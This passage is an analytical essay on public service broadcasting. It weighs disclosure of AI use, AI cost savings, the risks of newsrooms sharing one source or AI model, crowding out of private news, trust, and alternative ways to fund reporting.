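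Hiding AI use avoids a loss of trust only until somebody finds out. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a broadcaster by 0.4 points, as in Toff and Simon's experiment, and exposure would lower it by 3 points (a guess). Hiding AI use then loses more trust on average if the chance of exposure is above 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 13%. If each hidden use has a 1% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does passes that threshold after 15 articles and reaches 63% after 100. AI detectors now catch nearly all fully AI-generated text, so the real risk for a broadcaster with determined critics is probably higher.

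Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* also argues that hiding AI use could do more damage than disclosing it, and that openness is part of journalists' ethics. A public broadcaster has a further reason to disclose, because the public pays for its work and has a right to know how it is made, even if knowing lowers some people's trust.

A sensible compromise is a one-line note on what AI did and who checked it, with the sources and a link to more detail. Many participants in Prajod and colleagues' study suggested something similar. The EBU's magazine has a similar note below a conference report, explaining that AI transcribed and drafted the text and that editors checked it. But a label doesn't make it acceptable to include material that shouldn't be there, as ZDF's fake arrest shows.

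### Where do the savings go?

Public broadcasters' combined funding fell by 9% in real terms over a decade, according to the EBU. To return to the earlier level, they would need about €4 billion a year more than they had in 2024.

The savings that broadcasters report from AI are tiny compared with the 150 posts that NRK is cutting. The EBU's magazine says that ITV, a British commercial broadcaster with public service duties, saved more than 2,000 hours of staff time in six months by letting teams automate routine tasks. That is roughly the work of two full-time employees, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone spent the saved hours on reporting.

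Checking AI's work uses up some of the savings. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that requiring a person to intervene in every decision undercuts the aim of speeding tasks up. In the earlier example of the chemical plant fire, each story cost £2,000 without AI and £1,703 with it, so a newsroom with £200,000 could produce 100 stories without AI. After a 9% cut it has £182,000, enough for 91 stories without AI or 106 with it. If an editor's checks add £150 to the cost of each AI-assisted story, the 106 falls to 98, so AI makes up for most of the cut but not all of it.

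## Would other institutions do the job better?

Subsidies, donations or vouchers could pay for much of the reporting that public broadcasters do now, though probably not for a news source that the whole public uses. Wikipedia, crowd-written notes and AI can't replace a newsroom, because they depend on somebody else to find things out first. Several of the main objections to public broadcasting are still good reasons to keep other newsrooms running alongside it.

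### One source can mislead everyone at once

If everybody relies on one broadcaster, everybody is wrong when it is. Suppose three outlets report on whether a minister has resigned, and each gets this sort of thing right 90% of the time. A reader believes whatever at least two of them report. If their errors are independent, the chance that she is right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

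If all three copy the same source, she is right only 90% of the time, and might as well have read one of them.

Copying also makes news look more certain than it is, because readers see matching headlines whether outlets reported independently or copied one source. Three independent outlets agree 73% of the time, and when they do, they are right 99.9% of the time. Three outlets that copy one source always agree, but they are right only 90% of the time.

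A very good broadcaster can do better than several mediocre outlets. One that is right 98% of the time beats the majority of three that are each right 90% of the time. But rivals still help. A reader who goes by the majority of the broadcaster and two independent 90% outlets is right 98.6% of the time, and makes about a third fewer mistakes than if she relied on the broadcaster alone. This benefit disappears if the two rivals just repeat the broadcaster's stories.

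The BBC dominates British news, and about 77% of adults use it for news each month, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom says BBC still meeting public service commitments*. In November 2025 its director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned over a *Panorama* programme that had misleadingly edited a speech by Donald Trump, IBC reports. The edit became widely known because the *Daily Telegraph*, a newspaper often hostile to the BBC, published a leaked internal memo, and the public might never have heard about it if the BBC had been the country's only news outlet.

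Newsrooms that use the same AI model could lose their independence without noticing. Suppose five of them ask the model to summarise a 400-page report on a rail crash, and it misses a paragraph that blames the signalling company. All five stories leave the company out, and readers take the agreement as confirmation. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a more general version of this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. When many decision-makers, such as employers, adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

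Using different models may not be enough. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that models can agree often just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always get the same 80% of yes-or-no questions right and guess on the rest, getting half of those right. Each model is right 90% of the time. They also agree 90% of the time, compared with 82% if their errors were spread at random, although neither has influenced the other.

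This is a good reason not to blame the models for copying each other, but it doesn't help the reader. If she asks three such models and goes with the majority, she is still right only 90% of the time, because the same questions are hard for all of them. A fourth model wouldn't help. Somebody has to get more evidence, for example by phoning the minister's office.

Public broadcasters should therefore be careful about what they share with one another. A joint fact-checking network saves small broadcasters money, but if they all publish one team's conclusion without checking it, any mistake in it will reach all their audiences at once.

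### Does free public news drive out private news?

A dominant broadcaster would do more harm if it also put its rivals out of business, but this doesn't seem to happen much at the national level. *Crowding Out* (Sehl, Fletcher and Picard, 2020) examined broadcasting and online news in all 28 countries then in the EU. If public broadcasters crowded out private news, commercial outlets should have less money, smaller audiences and fewer paying readers where public media are strong. Sehl, Fletcher and Picard found "little to no support" for this.

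Surveys of individuals give similar results. In the Reuters Institute's *Does public service media crowd out private news publishers?*, Nielsen describes a 2017 study in which he and Fletcher found no significant negative link in six countries between using public service news and paying for online news. The University of Zurich's *SRG Not Crowding Out Private News Media* reports that people in Switzerland who use the public broadcaster's news read more commuter, tabloid and subscription newspapers than people who don't. Nielsen suggests that public news gives people an appetite for news, and that they then go to private publishers for more depth and stronger opinions.

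These are all correlations, however. Someone who loves news will use the public broadcaster and pay for two newspapers, but might have paid for a third if the public site didn't exist. The Nordic countries have popular public broadcasters and many people who pay for online news, but they are also rich, and newspaper reading has long been popular there.

The University of Fribourg's *"Crowding out" by the SRG?* examined more directly what would happen without the public site. Researchers surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland in late 2024 using conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices. The choices show how much each feature is worth to them, and researchers used them to simulate a market without SRF News, the public broadcaster's German-language online service. Most of the benefit went to free private sites, and private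 publishers sold very few extra subscriptions. These were hypothetical choices, and people may act differently with real money, but the result makes sense because most people who lose a free news site will look for another free one.

The EBU has published more optimistic figures from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. EBU's *New Study* (2025) reported that public online news did not reduce commercial providers' reach or revenue across Europe. EBU's *New study finds Yle's online news boosts commercial publishers in Finland* (2026) adds that the European research linked a doubling of public online news output to a 28% rise in commercial news revenue. It also reports that Finns who use the public broadcaster Yle's online news are 6.7 percentage points more likely to use commercial publishers' online news.

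The word "boosts" in that title goes beyond the evidence. The 28% more likely arises because countries where people care about news have more of both public and commercial news. If it were causal, publishers would earn over a quarter more when a public broadcaster doubled its output, which seems implausible. The figures are still hard to reconcile with public media crowding out commercial news on a large scale.

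Publishers reply that this research misses some of the harm. News Media Europe (2026), which represents them, argues that studies of existing outlets can't count the ventures that nobody launched because a free competitor already existed. This is a fair point but very hard to test. The group also cites a 2023 survey in which 48% of Danes without a news subscription gave free alternatives, including the public broadcaster DR, as their main reason. But "free alternatives" also covers every other free site, and in the Swiss simulation most people went to those.

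### Local written news is a harder case

Two written stories about the same council meeting are close substitutes, unlike a television bulletin and a local newspaper. Public media therefore seem most likely to crowd out private publishers in local text news, where those publishers also have the least money to spare.

In 2023, the BBC expanded its local online news in England, by more in some areas than in others. Ofcom's *Review of local media in the UK* (2024) used this variation to test whether the BBC was taking readers from local commercial publishers. It found no significant evidence that the publishers' page views fell more where the BBC added more stories. Their page views were already falling before the BBC expanded. Ofcom accepts that the BBC may have worsened the decline to some degree, and that it may be displacing publishers in certain places.

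Publishers point to other Ofcom data. The BBC's share of local news page views in England rose from 20% in 2022 to 34% in 2024, according to Behind Local News, in *MPs see it, publishers see it*. In Wales, where the BBC expanded less, its share stayed the same.

A rising share doesn't prove that the BBC took readers from other publishers. Suppose that in 2022 publishers had 80 million page views and the BBC had 20 million. If the BBC's views rose to 41 million and the publishers lost none, the BBC's share would still go from 20% to 34%. The comparison with Wales has the same problem. A faster fall in publishers' own page views in England than in Wales would be stronger evidence.

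But an effect too small to show up in the statistics could still close a newspaper. Ofcom predicted that the expansion would cost online local news providers less than 1% of their total revenue. An average loss of 0.9% could mean that every site loses 0.9%, or that one site in ten loses 9% and the rest lose nothing. A site that earns £200,000 a year and spends £190,000 would still make a profit if it lost 0.9% of its revenue, but would run a deficit of £8,000 a year if it lost 9%.

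News Media Europe wants EU rules to limit public broadcasters' written news to text that directly accompanies a particular programme. This would protect local publishers, but it would also weaken public broadcasters, because many people now get their news on phones and through AI assistants that mostly work from text. A more targeted solution is for the BBC to do less in towns that a local paper already covers, and to help pay for reporting that both can use. It already funds local democracy reporters who work at local papers.

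### When people trust a broadcaster that is wrong

All this assumes that more trust in a good source is good. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, calls the aim of more trust "stupid". She argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she also rejects the usual task of rebuilding trust, because trust is other people's response and an institution can't produce it directly. An institution can only be trustworthy and give people evidence that it is.

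O'Neill cares about trust, but she argues that it is valuable only when it is well placed. Her 2002 BBC lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, begin with Confucius' advice that a ruler should give up weapons and food before trust.

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a broadcaster aims only for trust. Two broadcasters each publish 100 reports, and everyone sees all of them. Broadcaster A gets 95 reports right, and 60 out of 100 people believe its reports. Broadcaster B gets 70 right, and 90 out of 100 people believe them.

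| | True reports believed | False reports believed | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, less trusted | 5,700 | 300 | 3,800 |
| B: inaccurate, more trusted | 6,300 | 2,700 | 700 |

B scores higher than A in a trust survey and conveys more true information, but it also misleads people nine times as often. Persuading ten more people to trust A would add 950 true beliefs and 50 false ones, while the same increase for B would add 700 true and 300 false. More trust in B could easily do more harm than good if the false reports are about medicines or elections.

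O'Neill recommends judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. After the *Panorama* edit, a sensible viewer might check the full recording the next time a BBC documentary quotes a politician, but she has no reason to stop believing the BBC's flood warnings. Surveys that measure trust with a single score can't show this difference. Ofcom's 2026 figures, reported in RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* (2026), are a little more detailed. Among people who use BBC news, 65% rate it highly for accuracy and 54% for impartiality.

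A broadcaster that took O'Neill's advice would spend less on advertising how trusted it is and more on making itself easy to check. It could publish full interviews alongside the edited versions, link to documents, and keep a prominent list of corrections. It would also have to accept that a correction may lower its trust score for a while. Regulators can help by measuring errors directly. In November 2026, Ofcom published an enforceable code for the BBC's online material that covers accuracy and impartiality and sets out how complaints will be handled.

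The weakness of this approach is that few people will check for themselves whether the broadcaster deserves their trust. Most will rely on a friend, a politician or a rival newspaper to tell them, and some of these sources will have reasons to mislead them. Independent rivals are useful here too, since they have the skill and the motive to look for mistakes.

### Should the state pay for news at all?

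Some liberals object to publicly funded news even if it is accurate and its rivals are thriving. In Current, Benson quotes Vivian Schiller, who once ran NPR, as saying after the American funding cut that "mixing journalism and federal funding is just a recipe for disaster". She would prefer that communities and philanthropists support the stations.

Part of the liberal case is that news organisations are supposed to scrutinise the government but have reason to go easy on it when it funds them. *Governance of public broadcasters and television consumption* (2022) cites a theoretical model by Besley and Prat in which independent ownership reduces the government's ability to capture the media. Hungary and Poland are evidence that capture is a real danger.

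Another objection to publicly funded media is that people are forced to pay for it. Thomas Jefferson's Virginia Statute for Religious Freedom calls it "sinful and tyrannical" to make people pay to spread opinions they don't believe. He was writing about churches, but a conservative who has to pay for a newsroom she considers left-wing has much the same complaint.

Liberals also worry about uniformity. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described general state education as "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". But he would accept state schools as "one among many competing experiments", partly to keep the standard of other schools high. Applied to news, his argument would allow a public broadcaster but not a public monopoly.

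Defenders of public funding reply that private money brings its own biases. Silvio Berlusconi's channels, for example, carried news that favoured him. Private outlets can also come under government pressure, and Benson points to commercial owners who give in to politicians because they want government contracts or approval for a merger. Even attacks on public funding can be self-interested. When Los Angeles voters closed a city-funded newspaper in the early twentieth century, the *Los Angeles Times*, which had competed with it, celebrated the end of "a convenient dumping ground for the money of the taxpayers", according to The New Yorker.

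Benson and his colleagues compared ownership more systematically, using 3,450 articles from 51 news outlets in the United States, Sweden and France. Outlets owned by non-profit associations, foundations or religious groups tended to give more priority to public affairs and investigations than commercial ones did. Among outlets with a mass audience, public media in Sweden and France gave more priority to public affairs than their commercial rivals, though they did not necessarily do better than elite newspapers such as *Le Monde*. The articles date from 2015 and 2016, but Benson's review of other studies found that the patterns have continued. The study measured what outlets cover, which is only indirect evidence of how owners influence them.

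Markets may also supply too little news to replace public funding. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that protecting a news market from government isn't enough to sustain the press a democracy needs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism needs government funding to survive* estimates that journalism in the United States needs tens of billions of dollars in public money.

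The strength of the argument about power depends on how well a country protects its broadcaster. The argument about compulsion doesn't depend on evidence in the same way. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make people pay for news they distrust will still think so even if the news turns out to be accurate.

### Alternatives that pay for reporting

Sweden has long subsidised private newspapers as well as public broadcasting. For many years it supported the second newspaper in towns that had more than one, to preserve a choice of views. Benson writes that it now aims only to keep at least one newspaper in business in each market. The state decides which papers qualify but leaves what they print to their editors. This keeps several newsrooms independent of each other, which a single broadcaster can't do. Even with the subsidies, the number of journalists in Sweden fell by nearly a quarter between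 2013 and 2019, while staffing at the public broadcasters held steady.

Vouchers would let citizens decide where public money goes. Day's *We need democratic media, not corporate or state propaganda* describes the American media scholar Robert McChesney's proposal for a Local Journalism Initiative, which would give each county about $100 per resident a year, or 0.15% of GDP. A county of 50,000 people would have $5 million a year for local news, and its residents would choose which outlets got it. The funding per head would be higher than Britain's public funding for the BBC and its other public broadcasters.

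The plan would make it harder for politicians to punish a newsroom, since they wouldn't choose who gets the money. It remains a proposal, so nobody knows how people would use it, but many might pick outlets that share their views. The county would then have more reporting, but perhaps no source that both camps believe.

Non-profit news already exists on a fair scale. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, has more than 500 member outlets, and some do excellent investigations. But most are small and depend on donors. The outlets' readers also tend to be well educated and well off, even though the news is free. Benson found that the audiences of ProPublica and the *Texas Tribune* closely resemble subscribers to the *New York Times*. These outlets could have exposed the unsafe surgery at the regional hospital, but many of its patients might never have read the story.

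### Alternatives that depend on other people's reporting

Wikipedia runs on donations, and volunteers write it. Its rules require published sources and forbid original research, so it can summarise an investigation but can't carry one out. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 science entries, and they found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That is impressive for volunteers, though science entries are easier to check than breaking news.

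Crowd-written notes add context to misleading posts on social platforms. On X, a note appears only if users who have tended to disagree rate it as helpful. This is a clever way to find corrections that opposing camps will accept, which many public broadcasters struggle to do. But the most divisive false claims may get no note, because the two sides can't agree on one.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) says that professional fact-checks go through several rounds of editing, while community notes vary widely in style and anyone can write one anonymously. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) concludes that notes should complement professional fact-checking instead of replacing it. It also objects to profitable companies relying on unpaid volunteers for skilled and sometimes distressing work.

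AI systems can check claims much faster than either. In one 2026 test, the leading chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the foreign propaganda stories. But a company controls each system, and if most people use the same one, they will share its mistakes.

| Alternative | Who pays | Who controls it | Evidence | Does its own reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press subsidies | Taxpayers, readers and advertisers | Private owners and editors; the state decides who qualifies | Long use in Sweden, but no clean test of their effect | Yes |
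| News vouchers | Taxpayers | Citizens choose the outlets; editors choose the stories | None yet from McChesney's plan | Yes |
| Non-profit news | Mostly donors and foundations | Boards and editors | Strong public affairs coverage, but small and well-off audiences | Yes |
| Wikipedia | Donors | Volunteer editors | Fairly accurate on science in 2005 | No |
| Crowd-written notes | Platforms, with unpaid volunteers | Platforms set the rules; users rate the notes | Useful alongside fact-checkers, but with uneven standards | Rarely |
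| AI claim-checking | AI companies and their customers | AI companies | Good on many known falsehoods, weaker on recent changes | No |

Subsidised newspapers, voucher-funded outlets and non-profits could together replace much of a public broadcaster's reporting. They would spread the risk of error and capture across many newsrooms. But people who disagree about politics would be less likely to all turn to the same outlet in a dispute, since none would have a duty to serve everybody.

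The other three work best when they have plenty of reporting to draw on. Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's water is contaminated, and no journalist has looked into it. A volunteer can link to the water company's statement, and an AI system can explain what the contaminant does. Neither is likely to obtain the company's unpublished test results or persuade an employee to talk.
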